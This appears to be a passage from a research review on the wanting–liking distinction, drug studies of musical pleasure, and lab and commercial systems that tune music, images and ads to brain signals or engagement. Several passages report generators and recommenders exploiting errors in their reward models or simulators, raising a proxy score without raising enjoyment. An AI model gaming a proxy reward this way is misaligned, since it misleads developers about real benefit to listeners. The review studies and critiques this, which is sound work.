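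Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment that contradicts this prediction. Rats learned that one tone came before an unpleasant solution three times as salty as seawater and another came before sugar. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium overnight, which gave them an appetite for salt they had never had before. When the salt tone played again, neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that carries reward signals, fired at least as strongly as for the sugar tone. The rats had not tasted salt since their appetite changed, so they could not have learned that it had become pleasant.

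The salt tone started with a negative value, and multiplying it by κ cannot make it positive. For such reversals, the researchers instead add the natural logarithm of κ to the learned value. If the learned value is −1.3 and κ is 5, the result is −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3, so a cue that the rat avoided now attracts it.

A second experiment tested the multiplying version with two cues in a row, followed by sugar. The full formula applies κ only to the reward that a cue immediately announces:

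pull = κ · immediate reward + γ · value of the next step

Here γ, a number below 1, discounts whatever comes later. If the sugar is worth 10 and γ is 0.8, the first cue has a pull of 8 and the second a pull of 10. Doubling κ leaves the first at 8 and raises the second to 20. The neurons' responses fitted this pattern. Repeated large doses of amphetamine followed by a month's wait, or a single dose just before the test, amplified the response to the second cue in particular. Neither treatment similarly increased the response to the sugar itself. By analogy, sensitization to a music app would increase the pull of the "next" button more than that of a reminder that arrives hours before the person can listen.

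The formula gives the direction of an effect but not its size, because Zhang and colleagues chose the κ values in their simulations for illustration. They also assume a separate κ for each kind of reward, which would explain why people with drug addictions mostly crave drugs. Applying the model to music would therefore require evidence that repeated listening raises a κ for music. A song reaches dopamine systems only through hearing, memory and expectation, while addictive drugs act on them directly.

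### Dopamine drugs and musical pleasure

The animal research implies that a drug acting on dopamine should change how much people want music without changing how much they like it. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) gave 27 healthy people a different pill in each of three sessions: levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which pill was taken in which session.

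Compared with placebo, levodopa increased both liking (the pleasure people took in the music) and wanting (their motivation to hear it), and risperidone reduced both. The motivation measures included willingness to buy a song, according to McGill University's *Dopamine and reward responses to music causally linked*. The Sant Pau Research Institute describes the spending result as a difference between the levodopa and risperidone sessions. That difference is easier to detect than a difference between either drug and placebo, because the drugs have opposite effects.

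Antoni Rodríguez-Fornells, one of the researchers, said in the University of Barcelona's *Dopamine modulates reward experiences elicited by music* that enjoying a song and wanting to hear it again both depend on dopamine release. The experiment supports a weaker claim, since risperidone reduced people's pleasure but did not eliminate it. A summary of his work from ICREA, a Catalan research institution, presents the result as a challenge to the animal evidence and suggests that dopamine may play a different or additional role in abstract pleasures such as music.

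One explanation is that enjoying music involves anticipating it. A rat tasting sugar already has its reward, but a listener enjoys one chord while waiting for the next. *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids* (Mallik, Chanda and Levitin, 2017) cites an earlier scanning study that found dopamine release in one part of the brain before the peak moments of a piece and in another during them. If dopamine makes the waiting more exciting, it could raise ratings of the whole experience.

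Another possibility is that the ratings reflected changes in wanting. Robinson and Berridge have argued that people may be unable to tell a change in wanting from a change in liking, so a listener who feels more drawn to a song may report enjoying it more. Mas-Herrero and colleagues suggest instead that dopamine acts as a gateway to musical pleasure, which depends on learning, memory, attention and anticipation, all of which involve dopamine. A sweet taste, by contrast, needs little interpretation.

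If dopamine only makes people report more pleasure, a personalized music generator that learns from ratings could increase wanting while its developers believe they are increasing liking. If the gateway explanation is right, the ratings are accurate and the listener enjoys the music more. Ferreri and colleagues' experiment does not show which explanation is right. Because it tested single doses, it also does not show what happens to wanting and liking over months of exposure. Still, a single dose of amphetamine was enough to separate wanting from liking in the rat experiment, while a single dose of levodopa did not separate them for music.

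### Opioid drugs and musical pleasure

If opioids produce liking in humans as they seem to in rats, blocking them should make music less enjoyable. In a 1980 study that Mallik and colleagues describe, three of ten people reported less pleasure from music after an injection of the opioid blocker naloxone, and the study gave no data on the other seven.

Mallik and colleagues gave 15 people a placebo on one day and naltrexone, a similar blocker, on another. The participants moved a slider to show their pleasure during two favorite pieces and two emotionally neutral ones. With naltrexone, the average rating of the favorites fell from 6.33 to 5.78 out of 10. The smaller decline for neutral music, from 3.29 to 2.92, was not statistically significant. Even with naltrexone, participants rated their favorites well above neutral music on either day, although McGill University's *McGill scientists show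 brain's own opioids involved in musical pleasure* states that favorite songs "no longer elicited feelings of pleasure".

Even the decline for favorites is uncertain. Its t statistic of 1.72 is significant by the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, although a second test, which randomly reshuffled the data, gave stronger evidence. Side effects may also have contributed to it. Four of the 21 people who enrolled withdrew after bad reactions to naltrexone. In the pilot for *Music-Induced Analgesia in Healthy Participants Is Associated With Expected Pain Levels*, the same 50-milligram dose caused substantial discomfort, and feeling ill may be enough to make someone enjoy a song less. However, Mallik and colleagues checked for general changes in mood and anxiety and found no significant ones.

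Later studies did not reproduce the decline. Mas-Herrero and colleagues describe an experiment by Laeng and colleagues in which 49 people reported as much pleasure from music on naltrexone as on placebo, although the drug reduced how much their pupils widened during chills.

Mas-Herrero and colleagues then tested the effects of both blocking and activating opioid receptors. In separate sessions at least a week apart, they gave 21 people naltrexone, which blocks the receptors, oxycodone, a painkiller that activates them, and a placebo. In each session, the participants heard ten of their favorite pieces and ten pop songs that the researchers had chosen. They pressed buttons to report their pleasure as they listened, and could offer up to €1.99 for each song the researchers had chosen.

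Neither drug significantly changed the pleasure ratings, the number of chills or the amount people offered to pay. Because a small study can miss a real effect, the researchers also calculated how well the data fitted the hypothesis of no effect. The data strongly supported that hypothesis for pleasure and chills but were inconclusive for payment, so it remains unclear whether opioids affect wanting.

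The drugs did change the listeners' bodily responses. When people reported high pleasure, their skin conductance, a measure of sweating and emotional arousal, rose more on oxycodone than on naltrexone. The same happened when they won larger sums in a game, but not when they avoided losses. The drugs therefore affected responses to reward, even though reported pleasure did not change.

Berridge's distinction between automatic reactions and conscious feelings could account for this. Opioids may strengthen the automatic reaction to music while conscious enjoyment depends on other systems, including dopamine. But skin conductance also rises with excitement of any kind, so an increase may not mean greater liking. A generator that used skin conductance as its pleasure signal could learn to make music more arousing without making it more enjoyable.

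### Scans of opioid and dopamine receptors

Researchers can use positron emission tomography (PET) to test whether music changes these chemicals without giving people an active drug. They inject a weakly radioactive tracer that attaches to one type of receptor. The brain's own chemicals compete for the same receptors, so the more of these chemicals the brain releases, the less tracer should attach.

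Putkinen and colleagues scanned 15 women with an opioid tracer, once while they listened to playlists of their favorite music and once without music. More tracer attached during the music, including in the ventral striatum, which would usually mean that the brain was releasing fewer opioids. But women who had more chills had less tracer in the right nucleus accumbens (correlation −0.52), which fits with opioid release during intense pleasure. Putkinen and colleagues suggest that the overall increase in attached tracer reflects something more general, such as arousal, and say their design cannot show whether opioid activity rose or fell.

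With only 15 women, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.8 to almost zero. The analysis compared the women with each other during the music scan and did not use each woman's change from the silent scan, so those with more chills may have had less tracer in that region even in silence. The study gives some evidence that opioids are involved in musical pleasure but does not show that they cause it.

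A dopamine study also raises doubt about using brain signals to measure liking. In *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*, Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues (2026) played 15 people original and harshly dissonant versions of instrumental pieces. Listeners rated the originals 83.5 out of 100 for pleasantness and the dissonant versions 30.5. The amount of tracer attached to D1 receptors, a main type of dopamine receptor, was the same for both (1.22 on the study's scale).

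Among the 13 people with complete scans, slightly less tracer attached during music than during silence (1.27 against 1.31), which suggests that both the original and the dissonant music release dopamine. However, the silent scans took place around 9 a.m. and the music scans around 3 p.m., so the time of day could explain this small difference. A PET scan also averages over many minutes and could miss a brief response to a favorite passage. Still, a system that treated this signal as liking would have scored the dissonant music as highly as the original.

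### Surveys of wanting and liking

Drug studies are too short to show whether wanting and liking diverge over years of use. Surveys can compare light and heavy users, but they rely on self-reports.

File and colleagues surveyed 749 people about four types of substance and ten behaviors, including gambling, gaming, social media use and watching television series, but not listening to music. Participants answered detailed questions only about activities they felt they had overdone in the past year. The researchers measured liking by asking participants to imagine the activity and say how good or bad they would feel before, during and after it. They measured wanting by asking how much willpower participants would need to resist or stop the activity.

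Heavier users reported more wanting and slightly less liking, which File and colleagues consider support for incentive sensitization. They calculated intensity of use from how often and how much people used something. For each additional standard deviation of intensity, wanting was 0.23 standard deviations higher before the activity and 0.48 higher afterward, while liking was 0.09 lower before the activity and 0.07 lower during it.

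The survey has several weaknesses as a test of the theory. Participants took it only once, so it cannot show whether heavy use increased their wanting or whether people with strong urges became heavy users. The question about wanting afterward was about resisting for the next 24 hours, while the other two gave no period, which may explain why its result was the largest. The analysis also treated 2,770 reports as independent even though they came from 679 people, about four each, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Finally, needing willpower to resist is close to what people mean by having a problem, so some of the relationship between wanting and problematic use comes from the wording.

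Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, studied social network use in 411 people aged 18 to 30. Participants rated four statements about enjoying social media (liking) and four about having urges to use it (wanting). They first calculated how much of the variation in use could be explained by liking, then how much more could be explained by adding wanting.

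| Type of use | Variation explained by liking | Further variation explained by wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per day | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| Frequency of checking | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Problematic use | 5.4% | 12.4% |

Wanting was a much better predictor than liking of how often people checked social media and whether their use was problematic. Liking was a slightly better predictor of hours of use per day. If music is similar, a streaming company could learn more about wanting from how often someone opens the app than from how long they listen, and total minutes would be a poor warning sign of compulsion. But all these figures came from participants' own estimates, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

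Wadsley and Ihssen also tried to measure wanting without asking participants about it. In a computer task, participants pressed keys to move toward or away from the logos of social networks and other apps. On average, they took 666 milliseconds to approach a social network's logo and 784 to approach another app's. People with a stronger tendency to approach the social networks checked them a little more often, but their use was no more problematic. Automatic attraction to these logos was common among young adults, including those whose use was not problematic.

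Other experiments on social networks have produced conflicting results. Wadsley and Ihssen cite an eye-tracking study in which problematic users looked at images of social networks for longer than other people did, without finding them more pleasant. That is what the theory predicts, but two studies that used search tasks found no such effect on attention. In another study, people with more symptoms of Facebook addiction were quicker to approach Facebook icons, but a further study found no connection between this tendency and failures of self-control.

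Self-report also makes compulsive users hard to count. In Wadsley and Ihssen's sample, 29.9% believed they were addicted to social media, but only 6.2% reached the questionnaire's threshold for a disorder. The researchers conclude that people overdiagnose themselves. The threshold might also miss people who struggle to stop, and the study had no clinical interviews to test either explanation. A music service that only asked users whether they felt addicted would face the same uncertainty.

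### Distress and deliberate choice

Some researchers explain addiction without a separate system for wanting. On this view, people deliberately choose a drug because they expect it to give more pleasure or relief than anything else available, and distress makes the relief more valuable. Similarly, someone may listen to music until two in the morning because their worry returns when it stops.

Under the kappa formula, usage data cannot distinguish this explanation from sensitization. Sensitization raises the pull of Ben's app from 10 to 20 by doubling κ, and a stressful week could do the same by doubling the value he expects from listening, since the music now relieves his stress as well as entertaining him. Ben opens the app just as often in both cases. But in the stressful week he expects to feel better and probably will, whereas sensitization would draw him to music from which he expects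 no extra benefit.

The right response also depends on the cause. If distress is the cause, making the music less attractive could take away Ben's relief without treating the distress. The service could help by removing notifications and other cues if the cause is sensitization.

In File and colleagues' survey, heavy users of alcohol and other substances expected to feel slightly good afterward, while moderate users expected to feel slightly bad. The researchers had not predicted this and suggest that heavy users may have been describing relief from withdrawal. They also say it is unclear whether their willpower question captures use that people begin in order to escape a bad feeling.

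Berridge describes a study of people addicted to cocaine that provides evidence for automatic wanting. Under some conditions, they worked for infusions of cocaine and chose them over salt water even when the dose was too low for them to feel any pleasure or arousal. Working for an effect they could not feel is hard to explain as a deliberate choice. Distress could still account for much drug use outside the laboratory, and it could operate alongside automatic wanting in the same person. Music has no direct chemical action on dopamine, so relief and ordinary enjoyment are the simpler explanations for wanting to listen until someone shows that the desire is stronger than they can explain.

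### How far the split applies to music

It is worth measuring wanting and liking separately in any music service, because they are distinct in animals and predict different kinds of social media use. But the evidence doesn't show that personalized music would make people want more music without enjoying it more. Ferreri and colleagues' result suggests that wanting and liking rise together, at least over a few hours.

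A direct test would have to follow people over time. Researchers could randomly assign listeners to either a generator that adapts to them or an ordinary playlist, and measure wanting and liking before the experiment and every few weeks for several months. To measure liking, they could ask listeners to rate randomly selected tracks, since people who choose their own tracks will mostly rate what they already wanted to hear. To measure wanting, they could record how many times a listener would press a key, or how much money they would pay, to hear the next track. A four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI has already followed people in this way, but with conversation instead of music.

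If sensitization occurs, wanting should rise in the first group while liking stays level or falls, and the rise should be strongest when listeners see a cue such as the app's icon. To rule out relief as the explanation, the researchers would need to record each listener's mood beforehand and how much better they expected to feel. To rule out deliberate choice, they could tell listeners that the next hour of music will be mediocre and let them hear a sample. A listener choosing deliberately should then make less effort to hear it, while a sensitized listener would keep pressing the key when the icon appeared.

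Researchers could give participants levodopa or risperidone at the start and end of such a study to test whether dopamine's effects on wanting and liking had become more separate. Even if they had not, some listeners might be using the generator compulsively, since people can struggle to stop doing something they enjoy as much as ever.

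## Laboratory systems that steer media by measured or predicted pleasure

Some laboratories measure or predict a person's response to music, pictures or video and change the media to strengthen that response, whereas drug studies change the listener's brain chemistry and leave the music alone. A complete system would have to detect one person's pleasure, compose something new in response, and please that person more than ordinary music does. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately.

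### A playlist steered by brain signals

The closest test of a feedback loop that steers media toward pleasure comes from Keio University in Japan. *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025) describes the Chill Brain-Music Interface, a system that picks songs meant to give a listener more chills, such as goosebumps or a shiver down the spine. The researchers used earphones that record the brain's electrical activity, known as an electroencephalogram (EEG), from inside the ear canals.

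Twenty-four people each brought three songs that had given them chills. They listened to 90 seconds of each, along with three songs another participant had brought. They pressed a key whenever they felt a chill and rated their pleasure after each song. Pleasure ratings averaged 86.1 out of 100 for their own songs and 57.1 for the other participant's.

The researchers then built two models for each listener. One used up to 128 acoustic features, which a neural network had extracted from each song, to predict the listener's pleasure. It was trained on only six ratings, so a single new rating could change its predictions considerably.

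The other model estimated pleasure from the EEG. It learned to tell whether a four-second stretch of EEG was recorded during one of the listener's own songs or one of the other person's. On stretches not used in training, it was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That figure probably overstates how well the model detects pleasure. Neighboring stretches overlapped by two seconds, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so part of a test stretch was often already in the training data. Every test stretch also came from a song used in training. *EEG-Based Prediction of Music Enjoyment Using Deep Learning with Explainable Temporal Analysis* (2026) describes how random splits inflate estimates of how well such models work for new listeners, and the same reasoning applies to new songs. The model may also have detected familiarity, since listeners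 knew their own songs well.

Next, the system ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts by predicted pleasure and by similarity to the listener's own three songs. Each person heard four playlists in random order. Two used songs from the top of the ranking to raise pleasure, and two used songs from the bottom to lower it. In one playlist of each pair, the system updated the ranking after every song. It did this by converting the average output of the EEG model, p, into an estimated rating:

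estimated rating = lowest rating + p · (highest rating − lowest rating)

For someone whose earlier ratings ranged from 50 to 90, an output of 0.7 becomes a rating of 78. The system added this estimate to the six original ratings, refitted the sound model, ranked the songs again and chose the next one. This made it a closed-loop system, though it only selected existing songs.

### What the brain signal added

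The evaluation covered 20 people, after Kondoh and colleagues excluded two who did not clearly prefer their own songs, one whose decoded pleasure stayed near the maximum, and one whose recordings were noisy.

| Playlist | Average chills | Average pleasure (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Built to raise pleasure, with EEG updates | 10.5 | 69.5 |
| Built to raise pleasure, without EEG | 9.5 | 60.1 |
| Built to lower pleasure, without EEG | 6.3 | 51.1 |
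| Built to lower pleasure, with EEG updates | 4.9 | 49.2 |

The two EEG-updated playlists differed by 20.3 points of pleasure, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.1 to 30.5. The system could therefore raise or lower a listener's pleasure during a session of about ten minutes. However, the comparison is a weak test because one playlist was built from songs that the listener was predicted to dislike.

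The version without EEG is a better comparison for judging what the brain signal added. The EEG-updated playlist scored 9.4 points higher for pleasure and produced one more chill, but neither difference was statistically significant. The interval for the pleasure difference runs from −3.6 to 22.5, so using EEG could have increased pleasure a lot or reduced it slightly.

Even if the EEG-updated playlist really was better, the reason might be stricter song selection rather than the EEG. That playlist drew each song from the top 72 in its ranking (1%), while the other drew from the top 432 (6%). The researchers chose the wider range partly to limit overlap between the playlists.

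As further evidence, Kondoh and colleagues report that the pleasure decoded from EEG was higher during the EEG-updated playlist than during the one without EEG updates. But the system had been choosing songs to raise that same reading. The reading also did not match listeners' ratings of the playlist without EEG updates. They rated it above both playlists built to lower pleasure, but its decoded pleasure was slightly lower than theirs, by amounts within the margin of error. The system may have increased decoded pleasure more reliably than it increased enjoyment.

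Listeners rated the best playlist 69.5, well below the 86.1 they had given their own songs. The comparison is loose because they rated their own songs one at a time in an earlier phase, but gave each playlist a single rating that included a deliberately middling first song. Their own songs were also familiar, and the excerpts from them included the moments most likely to cause chills. Still, the result is no evidence that the system found music more pleasurable than what people already loved.

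### Composing from a brain signal

Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues, in *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models*, used EEG to retrain a generator. They worked with MusicGen, Meta's openly available music generator, and aimed to increase alpha waves, a brain rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second that is strongest during relaxed wakefulness. They recorded 49 people listening to 43 tracks and scored each session as follows:

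reward = (alpha power during music − alpha power at rest) / alpha power at rest

If alpha power rises from 10 units at rest to 12 during a track, the reward is 0.2. The researchers cut each track into seven-second clips, gave every clip the score of its whole session, and trained a reward model to predict which of two clips had the higher score. MusicGen then produced short clips, the reward model scored them, and training made MusicGen more likely to produce the clips that scored above the recent average.

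The predicted reward rose from about −3 to 9 over 7,000 training steps. Under the usual formula for converting scores into preferences, a 12-point lead gives the later clip a more than 99.99% chance of being preferred. Yet listeners' alpha waves did not differ significantly between music from the original generator and music from the retrained one (p = 0.381). Alpha power fell below its resting level with both generators, though slightly less with the retrained generator.

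The scoring method may explain part of this gap. The researchers gave every passage in a track the same reward, whether it was soothing or grating, so the model had only 43 distinct values to learn from. Training also included no explicit penalty for drifting from the original generator, which left more room for clips that the reward model overrated. The validation sample was also small, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

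Even if the system had succeeded, it would not have optimized for each listener's pleasure. Neupane and colleagues pooled the rewards across people, and alpha waves don't reliably track pleasure, since a thrilling song could lower them while giving great pleasure. They plan to adapt the system to individuals and run it in real time.

*MindMelody* (2026) describes a system that already generates music in real time. It uses EEG to estimate how good and how energized the listener feels, has a language model plan suitable music, and adjusts the generator as the brain signal changes. In a short listening test, people rated its music as more helpful than the alternatives. *Foundation Models for Cross-Domain EEG Analysis Application* (2025) describes an earlier prototype by Wijethunge and colleagues that used EEG to find the passages that relaxed a person, then had MusicGen compose personalized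 music to reduce stress. Both systems connect a brain signal to a generator, but they target the listener's mood, and someone can be calm without enjoying the music.

### Composing from rankings and favorite songs

A generator can also learn about a listener without recording the brain. Hidaka and colleagues' loop learned from rankings by simulated raters. To test whether what it learned would carry over to new music, they gave the language model its full history with a rater and its written description of what that rater valued. For four of the five scoring formulas tested, the new pieces scored higher than pieces composed with no information about the rater.

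Most of that benefit may come from seeing ranked examples, which does not require a loop. When the researchers replaced the full history with 60 ranked pieces that the model had composed without feedback, results were significantly worse for only two of the five formulas. Removing the written descriptions from the original loop for five rounds changed the average improvement by only 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

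One formula used emotion-recognition software to score how sad a piece sounded. In an example that Hidaka and colleagues examined, the model picked up cues specific to that software. A system that used software to estimate a listener's feelings could likewise learn to raise the software's estimates rather than produce the intended feelings.

Mao and colleagues composed albums from people's favorite songs and personal details, and developed an automatic score that a future optimization loop could use as its target. A language model describes the listener's taste along six dimensions, such as energy and novelty. A separate run of the model describes the album with no information about whom it is for, and the score measures how closely the two descriptions match. Across 50 people, the score correlated at 0.64 with how much they liked the music and at −0.16 with how well made they thought it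 was. It therefore seems to track personal taste, at least for music that nobody has optimized to raise the score.

Mao and colleagues also found that an album made only from personal details matched the listener's profile about as well as one made only from favorite songs (0.61 and 0.60), while using both raised the match to 0.74. However, the system built the target profile from both kinds of information, so the comparison favors albums that use both. Listener ratings would be needed to tell how well a person's age or occupation predicts what they will enjoy.

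### Training the listener

In musical neurofeedback, the person learns to change a brain signal and is rewarded through the music for succeeding, whereas in the systems described so far the software adapts to the person. *Music-to My Brain* reports three double-blind studies with 80 people in total. The researchers used an EEG marker of activity in the ventral striatum, the reward region that includes the nucleus accumbens, and had checked the marker against functional MRI scans. Participants heard music they liked, which became more rewarding as they raised the marker. According to *What is the Best Music for Neurofeedback Training?*, the sound in this technique becomes more muffled when a person does worse.

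People who received real feedback learned to raise the marker, and in the two studies with repeated training, they could still raise it afterward without feedback. Training strengthened the connection between the right auditory cortex and the ventral striatum while they listened to the training music, more than sham feedback did in the control group.

These studies provide stronger evidence of a working loop than the playlist study because the sham group controls for expectation and for hearing enjoyable music. They also show that such a loop can change the listener. A music service that rewarded a brain state with better sound might teach its subscribers to produce that state, even if no one intended it.

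It is less certain that the marker measures pleasure. In the 2019 study of chord progressions, activity in the nucleus accumbens varied only with uncertainty. People with a greater general capacity for pleasure were better at raising the marker, but this correlation does not show that raising it made the music more enjoyable.

### Images and videos made for a brain region

Vision research has gone further in generating media to produce a particular brain response. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) used models that predict activity across the brain from a picture. The researchers trained a separate model for each of eight people, who had viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner. The system converts a starting image into a set of numbers, adjusts them step by step to raise the predicted response of a chosen brain region, and uses an image generator to turn the result into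 a picture.

For all six visual regions tested, the best images generated for each person resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. In the region that responds to faces, for example, one person's images emphasized groups of adults and another's emphasized young children. A second set of prediction models ranked these images, and the eight people did not return to the scanner to view them.

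Chen and colleagues scanned six new people to test images aimed at the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Because they had no personal models for these people, they averaged the predictions from the original eight people's models. They started with 65 photographs that should have had almost no effect on the amygdala and altered them to raise the amygdala's response. The altered images were mostly faces with strong expressions, many smiling or open-mouthed.

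The altered images produced a clearly stronger amygdala response than the photographs they started from. But generating them had no detectable advantage over searching a collection of 72,000 photographs for the 65 most promising (p = 0.87). When images were altered to lower the response instead, the reduction relative to the starting photographs was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

The search also reduced variety, as images from its later stages often converged on very similar content. The researchers therefore stopped it once the predicted response had made 95% of its possible change. Personal models might have produced stronger results. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which tailored images drove some visual regions more strongly than images made for the average person or for someone else. None of these images were optimized for pleasure, since a strong amygdala response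 can accompany fear as well as enjoyment.

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two-second videos. The system describes each video with a list of attributes, such as its subject, lighting and camera movement. It generates candidates, keeps the 30% with the highest predicted brain response, and combines and randomly changes their attributes to make the next batch. This is close to the automated testing in the "hyperslop" forecast, except that it uses a brain model instead of users.

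After 400 image trials and 200 video trials for each brain region, the winning videos had higher predicted responses than nearly all the real comparison clips. Nobody has yet watched the winning videos in a brain scanner. Because the same model guided the search and scored the winners, some of their advantage may come from the model's errors.

### Predicted brain responses and replayed videos

If a model could predict the brain's response to media accurately enough, a company could screen videos or songs without scanning its users. At Meta, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) built *TRIBE*, a model that predicts activity across the brain from a video's images, sound and transcript. They trained it on scans of four people who each watched dozens of hours of television and films. TRIBE won a competition with 263 teams. For films unlike those in its training data, its predictions correlated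 with the measured activity at 0.21 on average. Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. In a separate check on two films that participants had seen twice, TRIBE reached 54% of the highest correlation the noise allowed.

In July 2026, Sahu and Pandey, in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, tested whether these predictions reveal which moments people want to see again. They used a later version of TRIBE, trained on more than 700 people, and the first minute of 48 popular YouTube videos, 17 of them music videos. For each second, they combined the predicted responses P at 20,484 points on the brain's surface into one number:

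drive = √(average of P² over all points)

Sahu and Pandey compared this curve of predicted response with YouTube's "most replayed" graph. Viewers often replay the start of a video, and the predicted response often fades as a clip goes on, so the two curves can correlate for reasons unrelated to the content. To account for this, they removed a smooth trend over time from both curves and correlated what remained.

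The average correlation was 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15, p = 0.23). The correlation for the soundtrack's loudness was similar, at 0.040. Results were also close to zero for five separate brain networks and for three regions associated with value and attention. The predicted response did not distinguish videos with more views or likes, though all of the videos were already popular.

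This is moderate evidence against a useful effect. The data were about three times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was one, and they rule out correlations above about 0.14 but not smaller ones. Unreliable replay data cannot explain the result, because a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.9.

Two earlier results were higher, but less promising than they looked. In a pilot with only music videos, correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, largely because people replayed the openings. A model then trained to predict replays from TRIBE's output reached 0.47, but Sahu and Pandey got the same figure without the brain predictions, by using the average replay curve of the other videos. With a stricter correction for time, the trained model matched a video's own replay curve no better than those of unrelated videos (0.14 and 0.15).

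### What averaging across people removes

Sahu and Pandey suggest that averaging across people may have removed the useful signal. Suppose a guitar solo raises Ana's response by 2 at every point in the brain and lowers Ben's by 2. The formula gives a drive of 2 for each. But their average response is zero at every point, so a model that predicts the average gives a drive of zero, even though the solo strongly affects both people. The released version of TRIBE has this limitation because its developers trained it on averaged responses, and it makes the same predictions for everyone.

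A model that predicts an average brain response cannot personalize media, but averaging is a weaker explanation for its failure to predict replays. YouTube's replay graph also combines many viewers, so an average response might be expected to predict it. An earlier study with real brain recordings had found that agreement between viewers predicted audience preferences, so Sahu and Pandey also trained separate models for four people and measured how closely the predicted responses agreed from moment to moment. That agreement did not track replays either (correlation −0.04).

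Another explanation is that TRIBE covers only the brain's outer surface and so leaves out the most relevant region, the ventral striatum, which lies deep inside. Sahu and Pandey cite a 2012 study in which measured activity in reward regions, including the nucleus accumbens, predicted which songs would become popular. That study compared whole songs, so it does not show that activity there would identify the moments people replay. Replays are also an imperfect sign of pleasure, since viewers may go back to catch a missed sentence.

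### Predicting mood

A system can predict what listeners do and report instead of their brain activity. The Canadian company LUCID worked with the research institute Mila to build the recommender in *Affective Music Recommendation*. It predicts the four signals it logs: the share of a track played, the listener's rating, and how pleasant and how energized the listener feels. Its data came from 939 users of LUCID's wellness and clinical apps, many of them older adults with dementia or milder cognitive problems.

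For users outside its training data, the model explained 43% of the variation in how pleasant they felt after a session and 38% in how energized they felt. It explained only 16% of the variation in how much of a song they played. Given one song a user liked and one the user disliked, it ranked the liked one higher about 74% of the time.

Most of this accuracy came from the user's history. Without it, the model explained only about 4% of the variation in either measure of mood. When the song was left out instead, the model still explained 40% of the variation in pleasantness and 38% in energy. The model could therefore predict how someone would feel, but it captured almost nothing about how the choice of song would change that feeling, which a system must predict to steer mood.

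The researchers nevertheless used the model as a simulated listener to train a recommender to raise both measures of mood. In the simulation, pleasantness rose by 4.0% and energy by 3.7% compared with a copy of the existing recommender, but ratings fell by 4.2% and the share of each song played fell by 5.2%.

A simpler recommender that always chose the song with the best predicted mood raised pleasantness by 27%. But it used only about 0.2% of the catalogue, or roughly 14 songs, and predicted ratings and listening time fell further. The developers kept the trained recommender from narrowing its choices this much partly by penalizing large departures from the existing recommender. They acknowledge that even the trained recommender's smaller gains may come from exploiting errors in the simulation. They avoided experimenting on real users during training because someone with dementia may be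 unable to skip a distressing song or explain what is wrong. They have yet to test the recommender under clinical supervision.

### The links that remain untested

Researchers have shown that software can select music that an individual will find more or less pleasant, that personal information can make generated albums more appealing, and that contingent feedback can help people change a brain marker of reward. They have also connected EEG to a generator in real time. They have not shown that a feedback loop that generates music for one listener's pleasure keeps increasing that listener's enjoyment, or that the listener enjoys its music more than their existing favorites.

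The evidence for the parts that work is also limited. Each playlist in the chill study lasted about ten minutes, and the amygdala test involved six people. Kondoh and colleagues declare that they all work for VIE, which makes the EEG earphones, and LUCID also helped evaluate its own product. Neuroscience News' *Hacking Musical Chills* presents the earphone system as a way to bring brain monitoring into everyday listening. Independent replication matters most for the earphones, because it is still uncertain whether they work better than ordinary personalization.

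Such a replication would be more informative with a sham control like the one in the neurofeedback studies. Researchers could use the same generator for two groups, guiding it with each listener's own brain signal in one group and a stranger's recorded signal in the other. If both groups enjoyed the music equally, the listener's own signal would not be improving it. If the first group enjoyed it more, and the difference grew over several weeks, that would be the first direct evidence that a generator can learn to please one person better by monitoring their response.

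## Commercial systems that generate media from user responses

Companies already train media generators on people's responses, on a far larger scale than the laboratories do. The responses are mostly clicks and purchases, and the generated media are mostly advertisements. Recommendation-as-Generation, which Cheng and colleagues described in June 2026, is the deployed system closest to a personalized generator. It makes video ads for Kuaishou, whose platform has more than 400 million daily users.

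### How Kuaishou turns a prediction into a video

The system describes each existing video with two sets of codes, one for content, such as objects and topics, and one for creative style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. To produce the codes, a model turns the video into two long lists of numbers, and its training discourages the lists from carrying the same information.

The system then compresses each list into a series of codes. It finds the closest of 8,192 reference points, records that point's number as the first code, subtracts the point from the list, and codes the remainder the same way. The first code might place a video among baby products, for example, and the second might narrow the category to feeding bottles. Two codes alone allow about 67 million combinations.

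Another model predicts the codes of the video that a user will want next. It takes in facts such as age, gender, region and device, along with the user's past behavior, and predicts one code at a time:

P(codes | user) = P(code 1 | user) · P(code 2 | user, code 1) · …

A conventional recommender would look for an existing video with the predicted codes. Kuaishou's system can instead give the codes and information about the advertised product to a language model, which writes a shot-by-shot script. The model was trained to imitate scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for existing videos.

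Three AI agents then carry out the script. One plans the scenes, another adds speech and music, and the last adds subtitles, effects and a call to action. In one example, the system produced an ad tailored to the profile of a woman aged 25 to 34 interested in baby care, household essentials and good value.

### What the training rewards

Cheng and colleagues train the system mainly to increase users' responses, with minimum standards for interest match and quality. In simplified form, each candidate's reward is:

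reward = response − λ₁ · max(0, τ₁ − match) − λ₂ · max(0, τ₂ − quality)

Response combines actual behavior, such as clicks, likes and purchases, with the engagement that Kuaishou's ranking models predict, because actual responses are too rare and slow to train on alone. Match measures how well the script and video fit the predicted codes, and quality covers the visuals, sound and effects. The two τ values are the minimum standards, and the two λ values set the penalties for missing them.

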